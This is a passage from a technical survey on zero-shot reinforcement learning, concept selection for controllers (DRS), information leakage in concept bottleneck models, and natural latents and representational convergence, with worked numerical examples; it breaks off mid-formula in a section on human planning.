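In zero-shot reinforcement learning, an agent trains without knowing its objective and must act well as soon as someone supplies a reward function, with no further training or planning. Successor features are one way to do this, but somebody has to choose the features. Forward-backward representations learn them from the world's dynamics. Let M(s, a, s′) be the expected discounted number of visits to state s′ after action a in state s. The method trains two networks, F and B, so that

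M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s′) ρ(s′),

where ρ(s′) is the frequency of s′ in the training data and z is a short list of numbers that selects a policy. For a reward that depends on the state, the value of an action is the sum of M(s, a, s′) r(s′) over all s′. Substituting the product gives F(s, a, z)·z, provided that z is the average of B(s′) r(s′) over the data. So the agent computes z from a sample of states with their rewards and follows the policy that z selects.

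Di Ventura and colleagues note that this method can in theory represent any reward, whereas successor features can represent only weighted sums of features. Representing every reward exactly requires z to have as many numbers as the world has states. This is because, for a fixed policy with transition matrix P, the table of expected visits between states is the inverse of I − γP, and a product of two narrower tables cannot equal an invertible one. In practice z is much shorter, so the method cannot represent every objective exactly. Di Ventura and colleagues compared several methods in a grid world with 104 states and found that their total errors were similar but came from different sources.

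Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues (2025), in *TD-JEPA*, tested a related method on 65 locomotion, navigation and manipulation tasks. It matched or beat the best earlier zero-shot methods, especially when the agent had to learn from images. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity*, searched for varied, high-scoring behaviours on 18 tasks by adjusting a z of 50 numbers instead of the weights of a policy network, whose middle layer alone has over 16,000 weights. On the tasks where rewards were rare or misleading, their method still found good behaviours, while every method they tried that searched the weights scored close to zero.

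These methods normally assume that the world stays the same. *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) also describes the transition probabilities as a weighted sum of features, so that both the reward weights and the transition weights can change. On unseen combinations of rewards and dynamics in a grid world, its agent reached a policy accuracy of 93.6%, compared with 86.7% for universal successor features.

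### What the policy still has to see

The weights w and the list z summarize the objective, and the policy usually takes one of them together with the full state, so none of this shows that a short summary of the state is enough. In the battery example, the single feature "at the shelf" expresses the objective completely. But its successor feature for driving off is 0.729 with three units of charge and 0 with two, so an agent has to know the charge to compute it.

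In *P-BFM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) build a humanoid robot controller around this division. People can specify a behaviour, such as raising an arm or lying down, with a reward that depends only on the state of the robot's body. A forward-backward representation turns the reward into z without any information about the terrain, so the same reward gives the same z on a flat floor and on rough ground. The policy also needs a sequence of eight depth images, joint readings and a short history, because the ground determines where a foot can go even though the reward doesn't depend on it.

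Because the objective was compressed into z, a robot given z alone could keep up the pattern of a movement while drifting off course or stepping in place in front of an obstacle. Wang and colleagues added separate, human-readable instructions for heading and speed. The choice of features also limits what people can ask for. *I-BFM* (2026) adds objects and contacts to the representation, so rewards can depend on where an object is or whether the robot is touching it.

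*TD-JEPA* is a partial exception, because its policy takes a learned summary of the state as input. Bagatella and colleagues train this summary separately from the summary used for objectives. In their example, a robot in a building may need joint positions and velocities for control, while its tasks depend on the layout of the rooms. The learned summary is a list of unnamed numbers, so it is no easier for a person to read than the original state.

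In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) tested how losing state information affects a forward-backward agent by adding noise to the states of a simulated walker. When only the backward network, B, received the noisy states, the agent misidentified its task. When only the forward network, F, and the policy received them, it misidentified its state. To remedy this, Jeen gave the networks a memory of past observations and actions, which makes the agent's summary longer.

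### Features with names

Some researchers write objectives in features that people can name. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) models a robot's reward as a weighted sum of task features. The user's spoken or written corrections help specify the features, and demonstrations help set the weights. This makes the objective easier to read, but a reward of this form does not limit which inputs the policy can use.

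In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, Lin, Lam and Fern (2020) build an agent that predicts the discounted future total of each named feature under its own policy, then computes an action's value from these predictions alone. In a spacecraft-landing game, the features include distance to the goal, velocity, tilt and engine use. The predictions are human-named successor features, but a second neural network combines them, whereas standard successor features use a weighted sum.

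Using named features did not visibly reduce the agents' performance. On the landing game and on balancing a pole, they did as well as standard deep Q-learning over ten training runs each. In Tug of War, a strategy game with thousands of actions, an agent with 17 features won nearly every game against its training opponent. A comparison network also had to pass its information through 17 numbers, but it had no named features to predict, and it never learned to play.

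The drawback is that someone has to design the features. The 17 for Tug of War record the damage to each of four bases by each of three kinds of unit, which base is weakest at the end, and whether the game runs to its last round. Lin and colleagues argue that many applications already have such features or can get them from experts with reasonable effort, but the features must also be expressive enough to determine the values of actions. They trained each agent for one objective. A new objective would generally change the agent's policy, and therefore the future totals that the network has to predict.

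The network that makes the predictions still reads the raw state. In one game, the Tug of War agent faced a large attack on its bottom base and had enough money to defend it, but bought almost nothing and lost. Its predictions showed that it was saving the money because it expected to do a lot of damage in the top lane later. A person also had to look at the map to see that this was a mistake, because none of the 17 features records where the enemy's units are.

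## Choosing readable concepts for a controller, and what happens when one is missing

Lin and colleagues needed someone to write the 17 features for Tug of War by hand. Listing many candidate concepts is usually easier than knowing which few a controller needs. Raman and colleagues automate the choice with an algorithm called Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), which picks the k concepts in a bank that best separate states with different action values.

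### How much a list of concepts merges

Raman and colleagues illustrate the problem with four positions in a ring, numbered 1 to 4. An agent can step left, step right or stay, and it earns 1 for each step that it begins at position 1 or 3. Suppose it sees the answer to only one question about its position. If the question is whether the position is even, the agent can move when the answer is yes and stay when it is no, which is optimal. With a discount factor of 0.9, this earns 9.5 on average over the four starting positions. If the question is whether the position is divisible by 3, then positions 1, 2 and 4 look the same. The agent does best by moving in all three, so it leaves position 1 when it should stay, and its average falls to 9.1.

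The Q-distance between two states is the largest difference between their Q-values for any action:

D(s, s′) = max over a of |Q\*(s, a) − Q\*(s′, a)|.

The abstraction error ε of a list of concepts is the largest Q-distance between any two states that the list merges. In the ring, staying is worth 10 at position 1 and 8.1 at position 2. Moving is worth 9.1 at position 1 and 9 at position 2, so the Q-distance between these positions is 1.9. The concept "divisible by 3" merges them and has an ε of 1.9. The concept "even" merges only positions with equal Q-values, so its ε is 0. A list of concepts is Q\*-irrelevant exactly when its ε is 0.

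Since Q\* depends on the reward, so does ε. Suppose only position 3 now gives a reward. The concept "even" merges position 3 with position 1, and no policy that sees only this concept averages more than 4.75. With "divisible by 3", the agent can stop at position 3 and average 8.6. "Even" was the better concept under the earlier reward, although the moves were the same.

A new objective therefore requires selecting concepts again. It also requires new Q-values, which Raman and colleagues get by first training an ordinary policy on the full state. That policy doesn't have to be perfect. In one of their test tasks, DRS still chose good concepts when they had trained the policy for only 100,000 steps.

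### What a small error guarantees

The guarantee for DRS comes from Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no state is worth more than 1/(1 − γ). If merged states have Q\* values within ε of each other, a planner that solves the averaged problem loses at most

2ε / (1 − γ)²

from any starting state. Averaging the merged states adds an error of up to ε at each step, which comes to ε/(1 − γ) over the discounted future. When the planner compares two actions, both values can be off by this much, so the action it picks can be worse than the best one by 2ε/(1 − γ). It may make a mistake of this size at every step, which contributes the second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

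| Discount factor | Highest possible value | Largest loss for ε = 0.01 | ε at which the bound becomes useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 200 | 0.005 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound on the loss is twice the most the agent could ever earn, so it guarantees nothing. The bound can also be very loose with a discount factor of 0.9. For "divisible by 3" and the original reward, it is 380, but the agent never loses more than 0.9.

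The best policy that exists on the summary has a smaller bound on its loss. Suppose each merged group uses the best action of one of its states. In any other state of the group, this action can be worth up to ε less and the best action up to ε more, so the agent loses at most 2ε per step, or 2ε/(1 − γ) in total. For ε = 0.01, that is 0.2 out of 10 when γ = 0.9, or 2 out of 100 when γ = 0.99. So a list with a small ε always allows a good policy, even when Abel and colleagues' bound cannot guarantee that a planner will find it. Jong and Stone's four-state example shows the same difference between a policy that exists and one that an agent finds.

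### Picking k concepts

Choosing the best k concepts from a bank is hard even for someone who knows Q\*. Raman and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard, which means that no method is known whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. DRS hands the task to a general-purpose optimisation solver. For each pair of states, a variable Y(s, s′) is 1 if the pair counts as separated and 0 if it counts as merged. The solver minimises the total Q-distance of the merged pairs,

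Σ D(s, s′) (1 − Y(s, s′)),

under four conditions:

- The list has at most k concepts.
- A pair counts as separated only if some concept on the list has different answers in the two states.
- A pair counts as separated only if every pair with a larger Q-distance does too.
- Among pairs with different best actions, at least a share ρ count as separated.

Because of the condition on larger Q-distances, the solver has to work through the pairs from the largest distance to the smallest. It chooses the list of concepts that separates the most pairs before the first failure. Raman and colleagues prove that, when ρ is 0, this list has the smallest ε possible with k concepts.

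Their experiments set ρ to 0.75 and drop the ordering condition, because keeping it led to worse policies in one of the tasks. The optimality theorem doesn't cover this relaxed version, which can select a list with a larger ε. Suppose twelve states differ only in the value of one action, which is 0 in ten states, 2 in the eleventh and 5 in the twelfth. A concept that singles out the twelfth state leaves ten merged pairs at a distance of 2, for a total of 20 and an ε of 2. A concept that is true in both the eleventh and twelfth states leaves one merged pair at a distance of 3, so its total and its ε are both 3. The relaxed version selects the second concept because its total is smaller, even though its ε is larger.

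The total may still be a more useful target in practice, since one badly merged pair hardly matters if the agent seldom visits those states. But anyone who wants the guarantee has to compute ε for the finished list.

Estimated Q-values weaken the guarantee further. If the estimates are off by up to δ, the strict version of DRS can end up with an ε that is 4δ above the smallest possible. With δ = 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.9, that excess adds 8 to a bound that is useless once it reaches 10.

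Raman and colleagues also have a version, DRS-log, for concepts that a neural network predicts with some errors. Suppose that each answer is correct with probability 0.9, independently of the others. If the true answers for two states differ, the predicted answers differ when both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. With two such concepts, the probability that at least one separates the states is 1 − 0.18², or about 0.97. This is why DRS-log may include concepts that would be redundant if the predictions were perfect. Raman and colleagues also show that no selection method is safe against errors in the worst possible places. One wrong answer per concept, all in the same state, can make that state look like a very different one.

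### Five control tasks

Raman and colleagues tested DRS on five tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), fetching a key and opening a door in a small grid (MiniGrid), playing the video games Pong and Boxing, and choosing insulin doses in a simulator of type 1 diabetes (Glucose). Most of the concepts are thresholds on quantities people can name, such as whether the ball's horizontal velocity in Pong is below −1. DRS could select a quarter of each task's bank of concepts, or 3 of 12 in CartPole, 11 of 44 in MiniGrid and 57 of 228 in Pong.

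Raman and colleagues compared this selection method with three simpler rules. The first picked concepts at random, the second picked those whose answers varied most, and the third, a greedy rule, picked those that best accounted for differences in Q-values. They rescaled rewards to a 0–100 scale and repeated each experiment six times.

| Task | Reward with exact concepts, compared with the best rival | Reward after a simulated user corrects half of the predicted concepts |
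|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 159% higher | 40% higher |
| MiniGrid | 28% higher | 87% higher |
| Pong | Lower | 4% higher |
| Boxing | 5% higher | 0.5% higher |
| Glucose | 44% higher | Not tested |

In MiniGrid, DRS typically chose three of the four concepts about which way the agent is facing, and the fourth follows from those three. The greedy and variance rules chose none of the four, although an agent can't predict where a step forward will take it without knowing which way it is facing.

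Once the Q-values were available, the selection took less than ten minutes in every task. In Pong, 228 concepts allow 2²²⁸ combinations of answers, but only 1,951 combinations occurred in 200,000 steps of play.

Even well-chosen concepts could not make up for having too few of them. In CartPole, policies with two concepts never scored above 38 out of 100, while policies with three concepts predicted with 95% accuracy reached 77. In MiniGrid, more accurate predictions made the policy learn faster, and more concepts raised its final score. In Pong and Glucose, even 95% accuracy wasn't enough for a near-optimal score.

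The results for user corrections are harder to interpret. Raman and colleagues deliberately undertrained the concept predictors and policies in every task except CartPole, so that there would be errors to correct. In CartPole, correcting half of the concepts raised the reward with DRS by only 7%. Unless the corrections hurt its rivals, DRS must already have been about 30% ahead, so most of its lead came from better concepts rather than a stronger response to corrections. Correcting three-quarters of the concepts raised its reward by 30%. Raman and colleagues also prove that a list with a smaller ε stays ahead at any level of correction. But the proof assumes most of this conclusion, because its premises are that a smaller ε gives a higher value when the concepts are exact and that the ranking of lists doesn't depend on how accurate the predictions are.

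Raman and colleagues also applied DRS to CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species with 312 candidate concepts, such as wing colour. Earlier researchers had chosen 112 of these by hand, and DRS chose the same ones when k was set to 112. With only 80 concepts, its accuracy was within 0.6% of that with the manual list. The variance rule, which doesn't use Q-distances, did just as well. Q-values are mainly useful for capturing the later consequences of a decision, and naming a bird is a single decision that has none.

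### How a concept bottleneck leaks

A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts and then computes its output from them. Many such models pass each concept on as a number, often an estimated probability, which can carry more information than a yes or no.

The robot at the charger needs three units of charge to reach the shelf, but it sees only the concept "charged", which is true with two units or three. If the network that predicts this concept outputs 0.8 at two units and 0.95 at three, a person would read both as "yes". But a policy can recharge at 0.8 and drive off at 0.95, which is optimal. Here the output carries information that the concept's name doesn't cover, which is called leakage. Training the whole model at once on its task encourages leakage because the extra information improves its results.

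Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines leakage using mutual information. I(A; B) is the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let X be the model's input, Y the right answer, Cᵢ the true value of concept i, and Ĉᵢ the model's representation of it. Task leakage means that

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y),

so the model's representation reveals more about the right answer than the concept itself does. At the charger, let Y be the best action, and suppose that two and three units are equally likely. "Charged" is true either way, so it provides no information about Y, but the network's output provides one full bit. A representation can also leak information about a different concept.

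A list of concepts C is complete if I(Y; X | C) = 0, which means that once the concepts are known, the input X gives no further information about the right answer Y. If Y is the best action and there are no ties, completeness is the same as policy-sufficiency for one objective. If the list is incomplete, a model trained to predict Y can reduce its error by encoding extra information about X in its concept values, which is called leakage.

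Leakage may also have affected the results for DRS. When a network predicts the concepts, Raman and colleagues give the policy the network's raw scores instead of rounding them to yes or no, to preserve information. A score for "ball velocity below −1" could easily vary with the velocity itself, and the policy could then distinguish more than 2^k states. This might explain why DRS trailed in Pong with exact concepts but not with predicted ones. Raman and colleagues' own explanation is that the concepts DRS selected there make better use of uncertainty.

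### Two ways to measure leakage

One measure of leakage compares a model's accuracy with the best accuracy achievable from the true concepts alone. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) applies it to pictures of clothing in ten equally common classes. The paper's incomplete list has six concepts that bear directly on the class. The concept "tops", for instance, covers T-shirts, pullovers and shirts. Someone who knew only the true concepts could do no better than guess one class for each of the six, which gives 60% accuracy. An ordinary concept bottleneck model reached 91.19%, so about 31 percentage points came from leakage.

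When the experimenters corrected this model's concepts, its accuracy fell towards 60%. Correcting a concept replaces the model's number for it, which also removes any extra information that number leaked. Setting the robot's "charged" to a definite yes would remove information in the same way, because the robot would then receive the same number with two units as with three.

This measure can't detect leakage when the concepts are complete, because the best possible accuracy is then 100% and the measure is always zero.

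Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, test directly whether a model's internal numbers leak facts that aren't on its list of concepts. They train one classifier to predict such a fact from the true concepts alone, and another to predict it from the true concepts and the internal numbers together. The uncertainty reduction ratio is the share of the uncertainty about the fact that the internal numbers remove. In MPI3D, a set of pictures of objects on a robot arm, the ratio was 28% for a fact that the experimenters treated as relevant to the task and 7% for one they treated as irrelevant, so a model can leak facts that don't help with its task.

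### What it costs to stop leakage

Almudévar and colleagues try to remove leakage by adding a penalty during training. Each yes-or-no concept has two target numbers, 3 for yes and −3 for no, and the penalty applies to any deviation from the correct one. The model therefore learns to produce nearly the same number for every picture in which the concept has the same value. The table compares an ordinary concept bottleneck with one trained under the strictest penalty.

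| Pictures | Uncertainty reduction ratio, ordinary → strict | Task accuracy, ordinary → strict |
|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% → 0.0% | 99.9% → 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (simple 3D objects) | 18.1% → 0.0% | 100.0% → 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 18.5% → 17.6% | 73.8% → 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% → 2.4% | 77.6% → 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% → 0.7% | 91.1% → 88.7% |

The strict penalty never reduced concept accuracy by more than half a percentage point, but on CIFAR-10 it removed hardly any of the leakage. A low ratio can also be misleading, because it covers only the facts someone chose to test. On Shapes3D, a milder penalty lowered the ratio to 2.5%, but the model still identified every object's shape. The strict model did so only 30% of the time, so shape information must still have been leaking past the milder penalty.

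Almudévar and colleagues argue that the lower accuracy isn't a defect, because it shows that the model relies less on information outside its concepts. That describes the model fairly, but it won't satisfy an owner who needs the task done.

Removing some leakage made the models respond better to corrections. On CIFAR-10 and the bird dataset, models with mild and medium penalties benefited most from corrections, while ordinary bottlenecks could make more errors when a user corrected several concepts. On AwA2, which had little leakage to begin with, all the methods responded about equally well.

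Another approach limits which concepts can affect which answers. In one of Kalampalikis and colleagues' models, the score for "T-shirt" can depend on "tops" but not on "shoes". This model reached 57.1% on the clothing pictures, just below the 60% limit, and showed no leakage by their measure. Without these restrictions or a rule making competing concepts mutually exclusive, the same design reached 90% by leaking.

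The simplest way to prevent a number from carrying extra detail is to round it to yes or no, but this usually lowers accuracy. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, recovers some of the lost accuracy by modelling which concepts tend to occur together, so that correcting one concept also improves the model's estimates of others. Suppose there are two equally common types of bird. In one type, the crown and the throat are each black with probability 0.9, and in the other with probability 0.1. Before any corrections, the probability of a black throat is 0.5. If a user confirms that the crown is black, the probability that the bird belongs to the first type rises to 0.9, and the probability of a black throat rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

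With all 112 concepts for the bird photographs, Park's model was 72.4% accurate before any corrections, compared with 67.3% for a standard bottleneck with yes-or-no concepts. Five corrections raised these figures to 96.9% and 76.8%. An earlier method that also models dependence between concepts reached 87.5% after five corrections. But in this version of the data every species has its own combination of concepts, so the list is complete. The experiment shows how to get more out of each correction, but not how to cope with a missing concept. If the list contains only "charged" and the robot's location, a robot at the charger can't use any statistical relation between the two to work out whether it has two units or three.

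### The case for keeping some leakage

In practice, most lists of concepts are incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a useful model then has to get the missing information from somewhere, so designers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. The main experiment kept only 22 of the 112 bird concepts. A bottleneck trained to name the species from the true concepts alone reached 47.61% accuracy. A hybrid model, which had 500 unnamed numbers alongside the 22 concepts, reached 73.31%. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well.

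A hybrid model can easily learn to rely on its unnamed numbers and ignore the named concepts, so correcting those concepts has no effect. Espinosa Zarlenga prevents this with an extra training objective. The program sets every named concept to its true value, and the model must find the right answer from these values and its unnamed numbers, which then need to supply only what the true concepts lack. The resulting hybrid model's accuracy rose as a simulated user corrected its concepts. After several corrections, it exceeded the other model's accuracy with all 22 concepts corrected.

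Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the leaked information makes up for what the concepts leave out and is separate from the part of the model that a correction changes. The robot's output of 0.95 fails the second condition, since correcting "charged" erases the information about the exact charge. In a test with only nine of 85 animal concepts, some models of this kind started out more accurate than a bottleneck without leakage but lost accuracy as they received corrections, even with the extra training objective.

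Espinosa Zarlenga checked whether the hybrid model still uses its concepts sensibly by looking at the five largest weights behind each species. On average, the hybrid model shared 4.31 of these five with the bottleneck trained on true concepts. Two bottlenecks trained on true concepts from different random starting points shared 4.45. A hybrid model without the extra objective shared only 2.01.

This is good evidence that the named concepts keep their roles, but it doesn't show what the unnamed numbers do. Five hundred small weights can together outweigh five large ones, and here the unnamed numbers changed the answer often enough to raise accuracy by 26 percentage points.

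Espinosa Zarlenga replies that, when the list of concepts is incomplete, they cannot fully explain the predictions of a leakage-free model either. This confuses the right answer with the model's answer. If a model receives only yes-or-no concepts, they fully determine its output, even when that output is wrong, so a user who knows the list and the rule can work out in advance what the model will do. The user cannot predict a hybrid model this way. Suppose the robot at the charger had a second, unnamed input that carried its exact charge. It would act optimally and respond properly to corrections, but a person would see it recharge after one "yes" and drive off after another, with no visible reason.

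Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that leaked information can include correlations that no longer hold in new conditions, but treats this as a general problem with neural networks rather than an objection to leakage.

Kalampalikis and colleagues compromise by giving their model an unnamed side-channel and switching it off at random during training, so that the model has to learn to use its concepts as well. The model reached 92.43% on the clothing pictures, compared with 57.1% without the side-channel. They also estimate what share of the model's predictive power comes from the concepts, and recommend keeping that share above half.

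The side-channel's outputs varied a great deal for T-shirts, shirts and ankle boots, which the listed concepts cannot identify. The outputs hardly varied for trousers and dresses, which the concepts can identify. A designer could use this pattern to decide which concept to add next.

### When a concept's name is wrong

High accuracy on a task is not evidence that a model's concepts mean what their names suggest. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) added bottlenecks to trained networks. On a standard 100-class image dataset, bottlenecks made of random mixtures of a network's internal signals were about as accurate as bottlenecks of the same size with named concepts. With enough mixtures, the next layer can recover the original signals and ignore the supposed concepts.

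To expose this, Schmalwasser and colleagues used artificial pictures of objects that differ in shape, colour and texture, with 36 classes. They first let each model learn its own final layer, then replaced that layer with the correct rule for getting from concepts to classes, which should work if the concepts mean what their names suggest.

| How the model learned its concepts | Accuracy with the learned final layer | Accuracy with the correct rule |
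|---|---|---|
| From pictures of the same kind as in the task | 100% | 100% |
| From pictures of the same kind as in the task, with a quarter of the concept labels wrong at random | 100% | 98% |
| From very different pictures of the same concepts | 100% | 21% |
| From labels supplied by an object-detection model | 100% | 4% |

Guessing would give about 3%. Random labelling errors did little damage because they averaged out during training, but systematic errors did not average out. If a labelling model marks "boat" whenever it detects water, the bottleneck learns a concept called "boat" that means "water", and the final layer learns to use it as a water detector. This problem is different from leakage because it can affect a concept passed on as a plain yes or no.

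DRS cannot detect such mistakes. Q-distance and ε depend only on which states a concept separates, so a water detector called "boat" gets the same score as one called "water". Someone still has to check the concept's outputs against the states they describe.

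## Whether different goals lead to the same concepts

Raman and colleagues' method has to select its concepts again when the objective changes. A designer could avoid this if some concepts were useful whatever the goal. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis suggests that such concepts exist. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a post that argues against the hypothesis, describes it as the claim that the world has fairly simple summaries that capture what matters for prediction, and that a wide variety of minds should converge on them. If so, an AI system trained for one purpose would share many concepts with people who have other purposes.

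*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which one observer can be sure that another's model of the world contains a given concept. The theorem doesn't involve goals, whereas Wentworth's repaired Good Regulator theorem and Nayebi's convergence result depend on which games or tests the agents face.

### Mediation and redundancy

Two observers, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about a pair of observations, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between the two with a latent variable, which is a quantity in the observer's model that isn't itself one of the observations. Alice and Bob may use quite different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable Λ natural if it meets two conditions:

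- **Mediation:** given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
- **Redundancy:** either observation alone determines Λ.

For example, let X₁ and X₂ be the positions and speeds of all the molecules in two separate parts of a container of gas at equilibrium. The temperature can be worked out from either part. Once it is known, the molecules in one part provide almost no further information about the molecules in the other. Temperature is therefore very nearly a natural latent.

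The theorem states that if Alice's latent is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation, then Bob's latent determines Alice's. By redundancy, Alice's latent always equals both some function f₁(X₁) and some function f₂(X₂). Because Bob's latent satisfies mediation, these two functions are independent once his latent is fixed. Independent quantities that are always equal cannot vary, so Bob's latent must fix their value.

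Conversely, if Alice wants this guarantee for every latent Bob might use, her latent must be natural. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also a function of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

Under the theorem, a person whose concepts are natural latents can expect a machine's model to determine them, but the machine may have other latents that no human concept determines. The theorem also doesn't limit how hard it is to translate the machine's latents into human concepts. If Bob's latent is the complete list of molecules, it determines the temperature, but someone still has to calculate the temperature from that list. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the two observers would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

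### Two thousand flips of a coin

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because the two batches are independent given the bias. The majority in the first batch nearly satisfies redundancy, because the second batch usually has the same majority.

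Wentworth and Lorell calculate that someone who sees only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, where a fair coin flip has one bit. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. A thousand flips show the bias to within about 0.03 either way, so the majority is in doubt for about 6% of coins. In an approximate version of the theorem, the uncertainty about the majority for someone who knows the bias is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, which here is 0.12 bits. The actual figure is about 0.04.

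The majority isn't a natural latent, though, because it fails mediation. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the majority accounts for less than one bit. The bias is a better candidate, and Wentworth and Lorell use the bias of a die as an example of an approximate natural latent. But no finite number of flips reveals a bias exactly, so Carol has to round it.

| What Carol records | Uncertainty about it after seeing one batch | Information the batches still share, given the record |
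|---|---|---|
| Majority in the first batch | 0.06 bits, from the second batch | 2.9 bits |
| Bias, in ten equal bands | 0.3 bits | 1.0 bits |
| Bias, in a hundred equal bands | 2.3 bits | Almost none |

A natural latent needs both numbers to be close to zero, but finer bands reduce one and increase the other. More flips don't solve this, because the batches then share more detail. With 4,000 flips in each batch, the two numbers for ten bands are about 0.2 and 1.8 bits. So even in this textbook case, the shared concept is a rough value of the bias, and the theorem allows observers to differ on the finer digits.

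Some pairs of observations have no useful natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact one exists only if some fact can be determined with certainty from either observation alone and the observations are independent given that fact. Suppose a floor is equally likely to be clean or dirty, and two sensors are each right nine times out of ten. Their readings are closely related, but one reading still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the floor. So "dirty", though an ordinary human concept, is far from being a natural latent over these two readings. It comes much closer if each observation is a long series of readings with independent errors.

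### Shared by everyone and still not enough

Lehnert and Littman's Training Lock has an exact natural latent. Suppose two people look at the lock at different times. Nobody touches the left and middle dials in between, while the broken right dial keeps spinning at random. Each look reveals the left and middle digits, and given these, the first look provides no further information about the second. The pair of digits is therefore a natural latent with 25 values, which are the same 25 states as the reward-predictive summary. It doesn't depend on any code, and it suffices for every code on those two dials.

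But this abstraction omits the right dial, so it fails for the earlier objective of turning the left dial only while the right dial shows 0. The right digit determines the best action now, even though it doesn't help predict what the lock will show later. Similarly, knowing a coin's bias is little help to someone who has bet on the 137th flip.

The right digit would be part of the natural latent if the two observations were photographs taken at the same moment. Natural latents therefore depend on which observations Alice and Bob compare, and the theorem assumes that they have agreed on this. An agent's goals can easily affect that choice. An agent that acts on what the dial shows now has a reason to compare simultaneous photographs, while one that only plans for tomorrow doesn't.

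An agent can also need less than the natural latent. If it only ever has to open the lock with the code (4, 4), the 16-state summary that mostly counts the remaining turns is enough, although it doesn't determine the two digits. The theorem doesn't apply to this agent, because its summary fails mediation. Wentworth and Lorell still expect many optimised systems to use natural latents. They argue that a system that predicts one observation from another, but can pass on only a little information, benefits from passing on only the natural latent. The argument is plausible for systems built for prediction, but they offer it as an intuition rather than a theorem.

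### How alike trained models are

Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner have criticised Wentworth's programme for remaining far from empirical tests. They add, in a passage quoted in *Results don't discuss encoding/representation of abstractions*, that research on the insides of trained networks is already making progress on a similar hypothesis. The reply is that plenty of informal evidence supports a rough version of the idea, and that experimenters can't yet tell whether they are measuring the right thing when they test the unsettled details. *The Plan*, a 2025 update on the programme, proposes checking the mathematics against ordinary physical systems, and argues that trial and error rarely works well until theory has narrowed the search. These replies are reasons to do the theory first, but they don't add evidence that the hypothesis is true.

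Most of the experimental evidence concerns the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as models improve, their internal representations become more alike, even when their designs, training data and training objectives differ. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but adds that researchers disagree about what the models are converging to.

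The result depends partly on how researchers measure similarity. One measure finds the items that each model places closest to each picture or sentence, and counts how many the two models have in common. Another, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole pattern of similarities between items. Two models could both place cats close to dogs and cars close to lorries, but differ in which animals they place nearest to vehicles. They would score well on the first measure and less well on the second.

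*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) recalibrated these scores. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han et al., 2026), the overlap between neighbours still grew with model size after the recalibration, but the growth in CKA largely disappeared. Gröger and colleagues therefore claim convergence only for local neighbourhoods. Shi and colleagues reply that the calibration itself, which uses the highest score over a model's layers, can remove the growth in CKA. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

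Models can also be similar before they have learned anything. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Randomly initialised models had a CKA of 0.864, while trained models had a CKA of 0.612, so a high score doesn't show that two models have learned the same concepts. The similarity that remained after training was mostly in the layers that process the input. It didn't extend to the later processing that produces an answer, so two models can represent a problem in similar ways and still use that representation differently. The similarity was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed.

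Some of the agreement may come from the training text. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), three of four models reliably grouped concepts related by topic, but only one reliably grouped synonyms that look different on the page. This result is better explained by models learning which words tend to occur together than by models sharing a deeper grasp of meaning. *an ontology of representations limits of universality* argues more broadly that current AI systems are converging on the world at a human scale, as human instruments and theories record it, and not on a representation that every possible observer would share.

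That objection matters less to a human overseer, who only needs the machine to share human concepts. A more serious problem is that most of this work is about text and images rather than agents that pursue different rewards. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly explored whether convergence extends to models that predict the effects of actions.

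### What people keep in mind when they plan

People who share a language still pursue many different goals, so their planning offers some evidence about what a change of task does to a summary. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, studied which obstacles people keep in mind while they plan a route through a maze. Their theory, value-guided construal, is that people plan with a subset c of the obstacles that makes

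U(π_c) − |c|

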